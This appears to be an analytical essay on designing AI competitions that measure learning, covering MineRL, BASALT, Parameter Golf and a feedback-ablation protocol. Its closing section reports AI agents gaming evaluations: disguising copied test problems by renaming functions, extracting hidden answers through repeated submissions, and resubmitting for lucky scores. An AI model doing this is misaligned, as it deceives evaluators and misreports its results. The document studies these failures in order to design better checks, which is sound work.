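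Clustering is a legitimate way to handle the encoded commands, because it works without anyone knowing what the numbers mean. But the team NoActionWasted found that with too few groups, rare but important commands disappeared, a weakness that hand-picked commands do not have. Another team, MajiManji, looked for commands that players gave rarely but in most games, and had its agent occasionally try one at random. This procedure uses no information about what each command does, but a team would be unlikely to think of it without knowing that Minecraft has steps, like crafting a pickaxe, that a player needs only once.

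The agent's running score also revealed some of what the encoding hid, because it showed which items the agent had already obtained. Several teams used the score to divide the game into stages and trained a separate network for each.

### Questions, reviews and a late disqualification

Numerical limits were easy to enforce because a program can count frames, but the ban on hand-written behaviour was much harder. Milani and colleagues report that the ban prompted many clarifying questions in 2019. Entrants asked them in different places, so the organisers answered some more than once and never had a complete set of answers in one place. The following year they made one FAQ page the only official source.

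In the first round of 2019, entrants submitted agents they had trained themselves, and a committee read the code of the leading entries to look for rules hidden in it. The review took more hours than the organisers had expected. Retraining the finalists also caused delays, because each run had to last a fixed number of days on a fixed machine and the organisers could not speed it up with more hardware. By 2021 they were reading code in both rounds, asking teams to explain doubtful cases, and disqualifying those that had broken the competition's rules.

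In the 2020 report, Guss and colleagues write that the encoding "completely prevented teams from action shaping and feature engineering". But in a footnote to the following year's report, Kanervisto and colleagues say the organisers had since disqualified the original first-placed team for breaking the rules. They don't say which rule, so readers can't tell which measure failed. The organisers disqualified the team only after publishing the ranking, even though they had retrained its entry from scratch on an altered version of the game and had planned to read every finalist's code.

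The disqualification lowered the best 2020 score from 72.51 to 39.55. Only seven teams scored anything in the final round, and the disqualified team had earned almost half of their combined points. The 2021 winner scored 76.97, which was nearly double the corrected 2020 best but only 6% above the original one.

### What the restrictions achieved

The 2021 winner, X3, also beat the best score from 2019, which was 61.61, even though the 2019 entrants could read the commands and choose among them. The comparison is rough, because the organisers changed the hardware and test conditions between years, but it suggests that teams learned to work within the restrictions.

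Entrants also built on each other's methods, which the rules encouraged by requiring them to publish their code. WinOrGoHome started from NoActionWasted's approach, including its clustered commands, and added several improvements, such as giving more weight to moments when the agent's belongings changed. This raised the score from 12.79 to 22.97. The restrictions also allowed unusual ideas. SneakySquids came third in 2021 by fine-tuning GPT-2, a model trained on ordinary text, to copy human players. The team found that it learned faster than a similar network trained from scratch.

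No agent found a diamond under these rules in three years, while the best agents in the open track did. Besides the cap on practice, Kanervisto and colleagues point to Minecraft's slow speed as a reason, since it means teams need a lot of computing power to try out different settings. The cap applied only to the final training run, so well-funded teams could still gain an advantage by running more experiments beforehand.

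Guss and colleagues admit two further limits. The organisers encoded the commands and belongings but not the pictures, partly because they wanted to encourage methods that learn from images. Entrants also knew the game was Minecraft, so they could choose methods that suit its long chain of tools, such as separate networks for separate stages. The researchers suggest training each entry on another game as well, which would penalise methods that fit only Minecraft.

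Participation fell from 1,115 people in 2019 to 707 in 2020 and 468 in 2021, although both later years had more teams than 2019. Submissions also fell in 2020, which the organisers attributed partly to the pandemic. By 2021 they thought the restrictions limited active participation to people already highly skilled in reinforcement learning, so they added the open track that year, and submissions rose from 490 to 1,190.

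### A contest with tight limits and an open method

Parameter Golf ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Entrants had ten minutes on eight powerful graphics processors to train the best language model that would fit, along with its code, into 16 MB. OpenAI wrote in *What Parameter Golf taught us* that it wanted an interesting research problem that would reward creativity and be easy to verify.

The score was bits per byte. The model reads a fixed collection of web text and, before each token, gives a probability to every token that might come next. If $p_t$ is the probability it gave to the token that did come next and $B$ is the length of the text in bytes, the score is

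$$\frac{-\sum_t \log_2 p_t}{B}$$

A probability of one half costs one bit and a probability of 1/1,024 costs ten, so a lower score is better.

OpenAI gave each entry another ten minutes to process the test text, with few conditions on how to use the time. In the contest's FAQ (Mintlify hosts a copy), the organisers encouraged aggressive and creative evaluation methods and reserved the right to disqualify runs that were not in the spirit of the challenge.

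Entrants quickly found ways to improve their scores without training a better model. OpenAI's example program cut the test text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the model had to predict the start of each block with almost no context. Overlapping the blocks, which is a sensible way to use a language model, gave every scored token at least 960 tokens of context. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026), an analysis of 2,037 submissions, reports that this lowered the score by 0.032. The best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 over the contest, so the change was equivalent to almost a fifth of the improvement.

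The time limit also allowed more training on some machines than on others. Maio, in *Return to the Competition*, describes renting machines with the same type of processor in several countries. One took 91 milliseconds per training step and another took 216, so the same code completed 2.4 times as much training in ten minutes on the faster machine. A cap on practice frames, like Diamond's, does not have this problem.

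### Why tables of word sequences lowered the score

By late March, many entrants were adding a cache of word sequences to their models. While the program works through the test text, it keeps a table of which token followed each short sequence in the part it has already scored. If "terms and" has come up ten times and "conditions" followed nine times, the table gives "conditions" a probability of 0.9 the next time. The program then mixes this with the model's own prediction:

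$$P_{\text{mix}} = \lambda P_{\text{model}} + (1-\lambda) P_{\text{table}}$$

If the model gives "conditions" a probability of 0.2, the table gives it 0.9, and the two are weighted equally, the mixture gives 0.55, and the loss on that token falls from 2.3 bits to 0.9 bits. The table takes up none of the 16 MB because it is empty when the evaluation starts.

Relying on the earlier text is legitimate, because someone using the model would also have it, and web pages do repeat text. But many of the tables did not produce real probabilities, so the scores fell much further than repetition could explain.

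The probabilities of all possible next tokens have to add up to 1. To save time, many programs looked up only the token that actually came next. A reviewer noticed this in an entry by newjordan (2026) around 25 March, but at first expected a corrected version to score about the same.

Looking up only the right token mattered because the programs kept their counts in a limited number of slots, and unrelated sequences often shared one. Suppose there are 1,000 possible tokens, and the shared slots make each of them look as if it had followed the current sequence half the time. A program that looks up only the right token gets a probability of 0.5, a loss of one bit, so the table appears to predict well even though it holds no information about what comes next. If the program had looked up all 1,000 tokens, the probabilities would have added up to 500. Scaled down to add up to 1, each would be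 0.001, and the loss on the right token would be about ten bits.

Two findings from entrants fit this explanation. *RFC*, abaybektursun's request for a ruling, reported that smaller tables, in which more sequences share a slot, could give better scores. Idan3011 (2026) submitted an entry that scored 0.3922, which became 1.5134 when another entrant corrected the probabilities. The same model scored 1.1478 without the table, so with the corrected probabilities, the table made it worse.

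Maio reports that OpenAI banned the caches on 27 March and applied the ban to earlier entries. That invalidated his own best score of 0.9642, which he had written about the same morning. OpenAI objected that the caches did not adjust the full set of probabilities correctly and looked ahead to the right token. The ban targeted this faulty kind of cache, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar found entrants still combining models with word-sequence tables in the last week of April.

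### Where permitted training ended

OpenAI did allow test-time training, in which the model keeps learning while it works through the test text, but only on tokens "you've already evaluated your model on". In one entry that OpenAI singled out for praise, the program predicts a piece of text, records the score, and only then trains on that piece before moving to the next. It discards what it has learned when a new document begins.

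The word "evaluated" was ambiguous. The entrant himanshudongre (2026), in *Record*, claimed a score of 0.1434 with a program that read the test text twice. On the first pass, it scored the text and filled a table of word sequences. On the second, it rescored the first 15 of the 63 pieces using the full table, which by then included everything that came after them. The entrant argued that the program had already evaluated those tokens on the first pass and that the model never changed. He or she compared the method to rereading the first chapter of a book after finishing it.

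The rule had a gap, and entrants writing on the same page disagreed in good faith about what it meant. OpenAI's reviewer closed the entry on the grounds that its second pass tested the model on tokens it had trained on in the first. The entry also meets the definition of a leak, since a model in real use does not have the rest of the text when it predicts the beginning.

A method called SLOT was an even less clear case. It leaves the model unchanged but adjusts a small set of extra numbers for each stretch of text. Maio's version fitted 1,536 numbers to 96 tokens and then scored those same 96 tokens, which lowered his score to 0.7406. He himself wondered at what point this becomes memorising the test.

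Another entrant had already devised a test for whether a program uses later text, which was to change one token in the test text and see whether predictions at other positions in the same stretch changed. A program that uses only earlier text cannot react to a token it has not reached, but SLOT did. When Maio fitted the numbers only to text he had already scored, he got 1.1775. He describes this as losing 95% of the gain, but his baseline without any fitting had scored 1.1602, so by those figures no gain was left.

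The objections to all these methods come down to one principle. The prediction for a token may depend only on the tokens before it, it must be a full set of probabilities, and the program cannot revise it later. If $x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}$ are the tokens so far and $v$ runs over everything that might come next, then

$$\sum_v P(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) = 1$$

If OpenAI had published this condition on the first day, along with a program to check it, entrants would have known that the faulty caches, the second pass and SLOT were not allowed. Instead they learned it from rulings on work they had already paid for. Maio had five dollars left in his computing account when the caches were ruled out, and he did not know where he ranked because OpenAI had not updated the official ranking since 19 March.

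### When most entrants use AI agents

The vast majority of entrants mentioned using AI coding agents. OpenAI says that this let more people take part and made speculative ideas easier to try. It also changed the organisers' work, because in busy periods OpenAI received hundreds of submissions in a single day, more than its staff could read. The average was 46 a day, from 2,037 submissions in total.

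Many submissions were small changes to entries already near the top. This spread both good and invalid ideas quickly. When an entry that broke the rules had an unusually strong score, other agents sometimes copied the idea and developed it further. Every entry was public along with its claimed score, so an agent looking for the best starting point would naturally pick the rule-breaking entries first. The double reading of the test text spread in a similar way. On 26 March, while people were still debating whether it was allowed, another entrant had already combined it with a second method, though it is not clear whether an agent was involved.

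OpenAI responded with a triage program based on Codex, its coding agent, which monitored new submissions and flagged them for human review. Entrants also built checking tools, which seem to have helped less experienced people avoid common mistakes. For the official ranking, OpenAI still reproduced every record-breaking entry itself. Paudel and Sheshappanavar count 61 verified entries, about 3% of the total.

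Agents may copy an invalid idea without intending to cheat, but they also cheat without a bad example to follow, as Chen and colleagues found when they left the labels accessible. Even if only 2% of 2,000 entries were dishonest, the organisers would have 40 to find. They cannot choose which agents people use, so they have to plan for the worse ones. Clear rules help, since an explicit warning prevented most of the cheating in a follow-up to that experiment. But organisers can only warn against methods that someone has thought of, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have foreseen the faulty caches.

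### Strict rules or side prizes

The case for strict rules is that without them, a contest rewards knowledge of the task and spending on computers. Guss and colleagues add that this problem gets worse when organisers repeat a contest, because each year's entrants know more tricks for the same game. They make an exception for tasks that matter in themselves. If a contest produces a better self-driving car, the car matters more than any general lesson about methods. A Minecraft diamond has no use outside the game, so a contest to find one is worthwhile only if people learn something from the winning method.

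BASALT's organisers avoided strict rules on method because of the effort involved, and offered research prizes instead. Allowing any method also makes a contest useful to more people. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend running an open track alongside the restricted one. They suggest giving the restricted track larger prizes, or closing the open track earlier so that teams can move to the restricted one.

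Side prizes can accompany either kind of contest. The Diamond organisers had strict rules in 2019 and still gave two research prizes, one for a system that learned only from human recordings and one for a system that did not use them, which had finished ninth. The organisers hoped the prizes would encourage later entrants to try unusual methods even if their scores suffered. OpenAI ran a separate track for experimental ideas in Parameter Golf and judged entries mainly on technical interest. Half of the entries on its leaderboard still beat the baseline, and the best reached 1.12.

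A side prize costs little and draws attention to the intended technique, but unlike strict rules, it provides no evidence that the technique works. When X3 scored 76.97 on the restricted track, readers had good reason to think that learning accounted for the score, because the organisers had tried to rule out other methods. The strength of such evidence depends on how well the rules are enforced, as the 2020 disqualification shows.

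An open contest can make up for part of this if entrants publish everything. Paudel and Sheshappanavar identified 84 techniques in the Parameter Golf entries and compared the average scores of entries with and without each. Most of the apparent benefits shrank to almost nothing when they looked only at the 429 entries that scored below 1.10 (lower is better). For example, GPTQ, which compresses a trained model, seemed to improve scores by 0.155 overall because nearly all the later and better teams used it, but it had a slightly negative effect among the strong entries.

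The one clear exception was a type of word-sequence table, which kept an advantage of 0.080. That result may be partly spurious. The researchers left out 48 entries with scores below 0.9 as suspected leaks, but most of the remaining scores are the entrants' own claims. A banned cache entry such as Maio's, at 0.9642, would have passed the filter. They also caution that the techniques associated with good scores in their comparison may not have caused them, and that only rerunning the entries with one technique removed would show which did.

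The work needed to enforce strict rules depends mostly on how many entries the organisers have to check. In 2019, the Diamond organisers retrained the entries of 13 finalists, and for 2020 they planned for at most 20. Retraining only the finalists' entries would still work in a contest with thousands of entries, provided the first round is hard to cheat in. Otherwise, cheats would take up the places in the final.

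However, agents make some of the Diamond rules harder to apply. A reviewer in 2019 could ask whether a person had written a rule about Minecraft into the code. An agent that writes an entry today has probably read a lot about Minecraft in training, and may use that knowledge in the design without its user noticing. Encoded commands would still hide what each number does, whether a person or an agent writes the program.

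## How to design a contest that measures learning from human feedback

Even if organisers enforce the rules on method perfectly, the result shows only that the winner learned, not how much it learned from people. The MineRL Diamond entries, for example, could learn from human recordings, from practice and from a programmed score, and the ranking does not show how much each contributed. To measure the contribution of human feedback, organisers need a feedback ablation, in which they retrain an entry without the feedback and compare the results.

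### The quantity to measure

Let $S_i(\text{real})$ be the score of entry $i$ when its training program receives genuine human feedback. Let $S_i(\text{scrambled})$ be its score when the same program receives the same number of answers, but random ones. The contribution of the feedback is

$$\Delta_i = S_i(\text{real}) - S_i(\text{scrambled})$$

A ranking of finished systems compares only the first of these scores. For two entries A and B,

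$$S_A(\text{real}) - S_B(\text{real}) = \big[S_A(\text{scrambled}) - S_B(\text{scrambled})\big] + \big[\Delta_A - \Delta_B\big]$$

Measuring the left-hand side more precisely doesn't tell judges how much of it comes from each bracket on the right. The first bracket contains all the differences between the entries other than human feedback, such as scripts, pretrained models and computing power. The winning vacuum cleaner program in the earlier example scored about 80% with its human choices and 77% without them. A rival that scored 70% with human choices and 50% without would have lost to it, even though human choices added 20 points to the rival's score and three to the winner's.

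Organisers also need a version trained without feedback, because training can improve a system even when the feedback contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. Normally a program rewards the model for each correct answer. When the researchers gave out rewards at random, the model's score on a standard set of 500 problems still rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, according to the conference version of the paper. Organisers who compared the trained model only with the untrained one would attribute all 29.1 points to the rewards, although the information in them accounted for only 7.7.

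Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gains to leaked test problems. When they showed the model the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly made it worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists two rival explanations, a side effect of the training algorithm and the strength of the original model, and treats the question as open. Whichever explanation is right, the scrambled version is useful because it shows how much training improves a model when the rewards carry no information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards for this purpose.

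Scrambled feedback can also do harm. Suppose an entry scores 60 with real feedback, 50 with none and 35 with scrambled feedback. The 25-point difference between real and scrambled feedback overstates the benefit of real feedback, which is 10 points. The other 15 points come from the harm done by the scrambled feedback.

### Tasks that need the feedback

If a system can do a task well without feedback, the difference between its scores with and without feedback will be close to zero however good the technique is. Researchers have found this problem in standard tests of reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues mention a simulated hopping robot that reached about a third of expert performance when given the same reward at every step, because staying upright longer earned more reward.

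Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, turned this into a way to screen tasks. They trained agents on fixed recordings, first with the true reward and then with two useless ones, zero everywhere and the average reward everywhere. For comparison, they also scored an agent that acts at random. If $T$ is the score with the true reward, and $U_{\max}$ and $U_{\min}$ are the best and worst of the other three scores, the loss from removing the information is

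$$D = \frac{\max(T - U_{\max},\,0)}{T - U_{\min}} \times 100\%$$

| Task | Score with the true reward | Best score without it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal in a medium-sized maze | 134.6 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Merging traffic | 160.3 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| Running robot, recordings of medium quality | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 2.5% |
| Hopping robot, recordings of medium quality | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 0% |

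On six of the 17 tasks the loss was zero, because a useless reward did at least as well as the true one. The learning methods resemble imitation, so when the recordings show the right behaviour, an agent can copy it without using the reward. Shin and colleagues tested preference learning only on the five tasks with a loss of about 20% or more. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes a similar screening with zero, random and negated rewards.

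Both groups had a programmed reward to compare with, which a contest like BASALT lacks. Its organisers could still screen tasks before announcing the contest by training their own example system twice, once with real human choices and once with scrambled ones. Tasks are likely to fail this test if the organisers also hand out good recordings of them, because a system that copies the recordings may have little left to learn from the choices.

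### A design in six steps

Researchers and organisers have tried most parts of the following design separately. Combining them in one contest is an inference from the cases.

| Step | Route it closes | Route it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the training code | Hand-tuning for the final tasks | General scripts, and knowledge in pretrained models | Tried in MineRL Diamond |
| Reveal new tasks or preferences | Scripts for one known goal | A menu of scripts for likely goals | New tasks tried in ARC-AGI-3; changed preferences tried in research |
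| Get feedback from new people through a fixed interface | Labels or code that entrants prepared themselves | Careless or untypical answers | Partly tried in BASALT |
| Retrain with real, scrambled and reversed feedback | Wins to which the feedback contributed nothing | Deliberate weakening of the scrambled version | Tried in research with programmed rewards |
| Plot the score against hours of feedback | Feedback that only picks a ready-made script | A script menu large enough to resemble learning | Inference |
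| Judge blind, with different people | Favouritism, and agents tuned to particular people | Behaviour that only looks good | Separate judges tried in BASALT |

Entrants submit the program that trains their agent and cannot change it afterwards. To measure the effect of feedback, the organisers have to retrain the agents with these programs and judge the results. BASALT's organisers also collected training programs, but planned to rank the agents that the teams had trained.

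After the deadline, the organisers can announce a new task or change what people want in an old one. Changing the preferences takes less work and gives the organisers more control. Shin and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated cart that has a pole attached. They used the same 1,000 random recordings to train agents to spin the pole clockwise, spin it anticlockwise or balance it, depending on the preferences they supplied. The pole spun anticlockwise for an average of 72 of the 200 steps in the recordings, and for 190 steps after training for that preference.

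Opposite preferences limit what a script can achieve. Suppose the organisers toss a coin after the deadline to decide between two incompatible preferences, and tell only the people who give feedback and the judges. If a system without feedback behaves in the first way with probability $a$ and in the second with probability $b$, it satisfies the chosen preference with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

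because $a + b$ cannot exceed 1. With $k$ incompatible preferences the limit is $1/k$. In the waterfall task, the organisers could draw lots between a waterfall that is visible from the valley and one that is hidden from it. GoUp's script for pouring water would still help, but the agent would have to learn from people where to pour it.

The organisers hire people the entrants have never met and collect their feedback through one interface shared by all teams. These people watch two short videos and choose the better one. BASALT let each team design its own interface. A shared interface would stop entrants from passing in labels or instructions as feedback, but it would also exclude systems that learn from spoken corrections or new demonstrations, so the organisers must first decide which kind of feedback to test.

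In a small pilot by Shin and colleagues, six people taught agents a goal in a maze through choices like these. The best version scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 with the true reward. Entrants can develop their programs without hiring anyone by simulating the choices on a task that has a programmed score, as Shah and colleagues suggested for BASALT.

**Real, scrambled and reversed answers.** This is the feedback ablation. One can think of the three versions as points on a single scale. Suppose a person prefers video A with probability $p$, and the organisers flip each answer with probability $\varepsilon$ before passing it on. The program then receives "A" with probability $p'$, where

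$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Each answer is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the feedback is real, at $\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{4}$ the signal is halved, at $\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}$ the feedback contains no information, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ every answer is reversed. All versions have to come through the same interface at the same speed so that the training program can't distinguish them.

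If an entry follows its feedback, its score should be highest with real answers and lowest with reversed ones. If it scores the same with real, scrambled and reversed answers, it ignores them. If real and scrambled answers both beat no feedback by the same amount, the extra training helped but the human judgments didn't. The scrambled version needs no human work, because a program can choose the answers at random. The reversed version needs human work because the agent's videos change during training, and someone has to judge the new ones before the organisers can flip the answers.

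To measure a feedback curve, the organisers save a copy of each agent after, say, zero, one, three and ten hours of feedback and have judges score every copy. This helps expose an entrant who has written a script for each likely preference and uses the feedback only to choose among them. With eight scripts, three reliable yes-or-no answers are enough to pick the right one, so the score would jump within minutes and then stay level. A system that learns the details of what people want should keep improving for longer. A very efficient learner could also level off early, so the organisers should include at least one preference that nobody would think to prepare for.

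**Blind judging.** The judges know the task and the chosen preference, but not which team or version produced a video. People who gave the agents feedback must not judge, because they might recognise an agent's habits or share tastes it learned from them. *BEDD* recommends including an agent that acts at random and checking that it scores badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village. This check catches inattentive judges, but not agents that have learned to look competent. Asking the judges narrow questions about each video, such as whether the fence has a gate, helps catch those agents.

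### What it would cost

Judges compare videos of an agent trained on real feedback with videos of its scrambled counterpart. If the feedback made no difference, each should win half of the decisive comparisons. Suppose the organisers want to detect a true win rate of $p = 0.6$. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of noticing a real effect. The usual formula gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

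The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% significance level and 80% power. Draws don't count towards the 194, so at a draw rate of 44%, as on BASALT's animal pen task in 2022, judges would have to make about 347 comparisons. The real version would then win 34% of all comparisons, lose 22% and draw the rest, which is a modest effect. Detecting a true win rate of 55% would require about 783 decisive comparisons, four times the 194.

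The 2022 judges spent 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons, an average of 5.4 minutes per comparison. Suppose a contest has three finalists and uses BASALT's four tasks, with ten hours of feedback per training run. The organisers train each version five times, for reasons explained below.

| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Judging real against scrambled | 347 comparisons × 4 tasks × 3 finalists | 373 |
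| Judging real against no feedback | The same | 373 |
| Judging real against reversed | The same | 373 |
| Giving real feedback | 10 hours × 5 runs × 3 finalists | 150 |
| Giving feedback to be reversed | The same | 150 |
| Total | | 1,419 |

That is about five times the judging work of the whole 2022 contest. At a hypothetical $20 an hour, the judging would cost $28,000, twice what the top three teams shared that year. The organisers would also need 60 training runs of up to four days each. The total excludes the intermediate points on the feedback curve, which the organisers could judge with fewer comparisons.

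The five runs are necessary because training involves chance. The same program can produce a good agent one day and a poor one the next, and 194 comparisons between two particular agents show only which of those two is better. Suppose luck in training shifts the win rate by a standard deviation of $\tau = 5$ percentage points from one pair of agents to the next. With $r$ pairs and $n$ decisive comparisons in total, the uncertainty of the average win rate is about

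$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{r} + \frac{1}{4n}}$$

With one pair and 194 comparisons, the standard error is 6.2 points, too large to establish a ten-point advantage. Spreading the same comparisons over five pairs reduces it to 4.2 points. The extra pairs require more computing time and feedback but no additional judging.

Running many tests also makes false positives more likely. Three finalists and four tasks make 12 tests of real against scrambled feedback, and if feedback never mattered, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one positive result. A standard correction raises the number of decisive comparisons needed per test from 194 to about 340.

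The organisers can avoid most of this work if they test only whether feedback helped each finalist on average over the four tasks. They can then pool the tasks and compare only real and scrambled feedback. That takes 347 comparisons per finalist, or 93 hours of judging in total, plus 150 hours of feedback. This is slightly less work than the 2022 judging, but it comes on top of whatever the ranking requires.

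### Cheaper options

Organisers have already tried separate tracks and research prizes. Both are easy to add, but neither distinguishes between what an entry learned from people and what it learned in other ways.

Supplying example programs that already use the intended technique, as Milani and colleagues recommend, is probably a better use of effort. Such programs could have spared KABasalt much of its software work, and the organisers can try the ablation on them before the contest starts.

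Organisers could also require one training program for many tasks. GoUp could write separate scripts for BASALT's four tasks, but doing so for 50 would be much harder. Judging need not require more comparisons if the organisers pool the results, because 347 comparisons over 50 tasks is about seven per task. Feedback would be more limited, since ten hours would allow only 12 minutes per task. This option is inferred from the BASALT results. It would discourage scripts, but it would not show whether an agent's success came from human feedback or from knowledge in a pretrained model.

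If the organisers can make only one direct measurement, they should run the ablation on the winner alone. With pooled tasks and five training runs, that takes about 31 hours of judging and 50 hours of feedback. It would have shown whether human choices helped a winner, which none of the options above can do.

### Objections to the design

An entrant can inflate the difference by making the version without feedback worse. For example, the program could show the same pair of videos twice and deliberately fail if the answers differ.

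Weak baselines inflate results even when nobody intends it. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), AI agents had ten hours to improve small language models. The best agent raised their average score to 23.2%. Before that, the models had scored 7.5% when given only the question and 18.1% with a few worked examples in the prompt. The gain is 15.7 points or 5.1, depending on the baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about reinforcement learning research. They think a trained model should at least beat an untrained one with a good prompt.

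The simplest protection is not to award the prize for the difference. If the organisers rank entries by their score with real feedback on the new preferences, and publish the difference alongside, an entrant gains no money by sabotaging the scrambled version. They can also compare each entry with the best version without feedback from any team:

$$S_i(\text{real}) - \max_j S_j(\text{none})$$

An entrant can weaken its own program but not its rivals'. This second figure again mixes the effect of feedback with other differences between entries, so it should accompany the ablation rather than replace it. The feedback curve provides another check, because the improvement between three and ten hours does not depend on the score at zero. A run in which a quarter of the answers are wrong would also help. A program that learns from the feedback should get somewhat worse, while one that sabotages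 itself when it detects bad answers may do far worse. The value of all these protections is inferred, and a determined entrant might get round some of them.

A second objection is that the design leaves useful engineering unrewarded. GoUp's agent built houses when no learned agent could, and someone who wants a house has no reason to care how the agent came to be able to build it. The organisers can give one prize for the best agent by any method and another for the best use of feedback on new preferences. Separate prizes are better than a combined score, which would again make it unclear where the points came from.

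Few teams may want to enter such a demanding contest. Only ten teams submitted agents for all four BASALT tasks in 2021, under much looser rules. A first round with simulated choices would make entering easier, because only the finalists would need human feedback. Low participation also matters less here than in an ordinary contest, because the measurement compares each entry with another version of itself. Three finalists would provide three measurements and the organisers' own example system would provide a fourth, although these would provide little evidence about methods that nobody entered.

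### Checks in automated alignment research

Some recent experiments with AI agents closely resemble open-method competitions and show which of the checks work against entrants that try hundreds of ideas.

*PostTrainBench* relied mainly on inspection. A language model read each run's code and data for signs that the agent had trained on test questions or submitted someone else's model, and a flagged run received only the score of the untrained model. In a later group of runs, this audit raised 23 flags. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent and also had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions in copied test problems, which made the copying harder to notice. Rank and colleagues caution that the auditing model may make mistakes.

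Every agent relied mainly on imitating example answers, and only one attempt in the experiment used a preference-based method. Like the BASALT teams, the agents were free to choose their methods and had a time limit, and they took the approach that was easiest to get working.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) tests agents by planting optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. Contest organisers could likewise leave a harmless decoy shortcut in their files and look more closely at any entry that used it.

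*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) has the most elaborate set of checks. Its agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception and flattery, out of small language models. For each behaviour, the agents worked on three to five tests. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean so that an agent could not succeed by exploiting the easiest tests. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0.

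They also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. Before each run, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it could not change, and a separate model checked the code against the paper and the rules. An additional test, hidden from the agents, measured whether the improvement carried over. The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on this test for all ten behaviours. According to Anthropic, whose staff took part in the research, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour.

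Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and one such attempt reached the top three. Repeated training runs guard against this, and Chen and colleagues trained each human idea in their comparison three times. The agents' methods outscored ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but Chen and colleagues do not consider this a fair contest. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

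These checks help establish that the trained model behaves better, but they don't show which part of the method was responsible. They also depend on good tests of the behaviour. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of tasks that are hard to judge, where both people and agents can miss the same errors and become falsely confident.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, came closest to the problem of the BASALT contests. They wanted methods for training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves. If $S$ is the strong model's score after such training, $S_w$ the weak model's score, and $S_c$ the strong model's score when trained on correct answers, the agents had to maximise

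$$\frac{S - S_w}{S_c - S_w}$$

On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the researchers scored 0.23 after tuning known methods for seven days. Nine agents scored 0.97 in five days. The researchers had removed the answers from the agents' working files and scored the predictions on a separate server, but they allowed unlimited submissions. Some agents recovered hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and resubmitting, concentrating on the five predictions they were least sure of. The researchers found that limiting submissions helped only if the limit was extremely strict, around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

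On two other datasets, the agents found ways to score well without using the weak model's judgements. For mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. For programming, they wrote tests and ran the code against them. Some of these tricks also succeeded on the harder problems that the researchers had set aside to test generalisation. The researchers therefore used only the chat data for the search and kept the other two datasets to check whether the resulting methods transferred. The best method transferred to both, while another worked for mathematics but failed for programming.

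Wen and colleagues recommend testing such methods on entirely new datasets. A more direct check would be to scramble the weak model's judgements. A method that runs the code to see whether it works would score just as well with scrambled judgements, which would show that it had not learned from the weak model.
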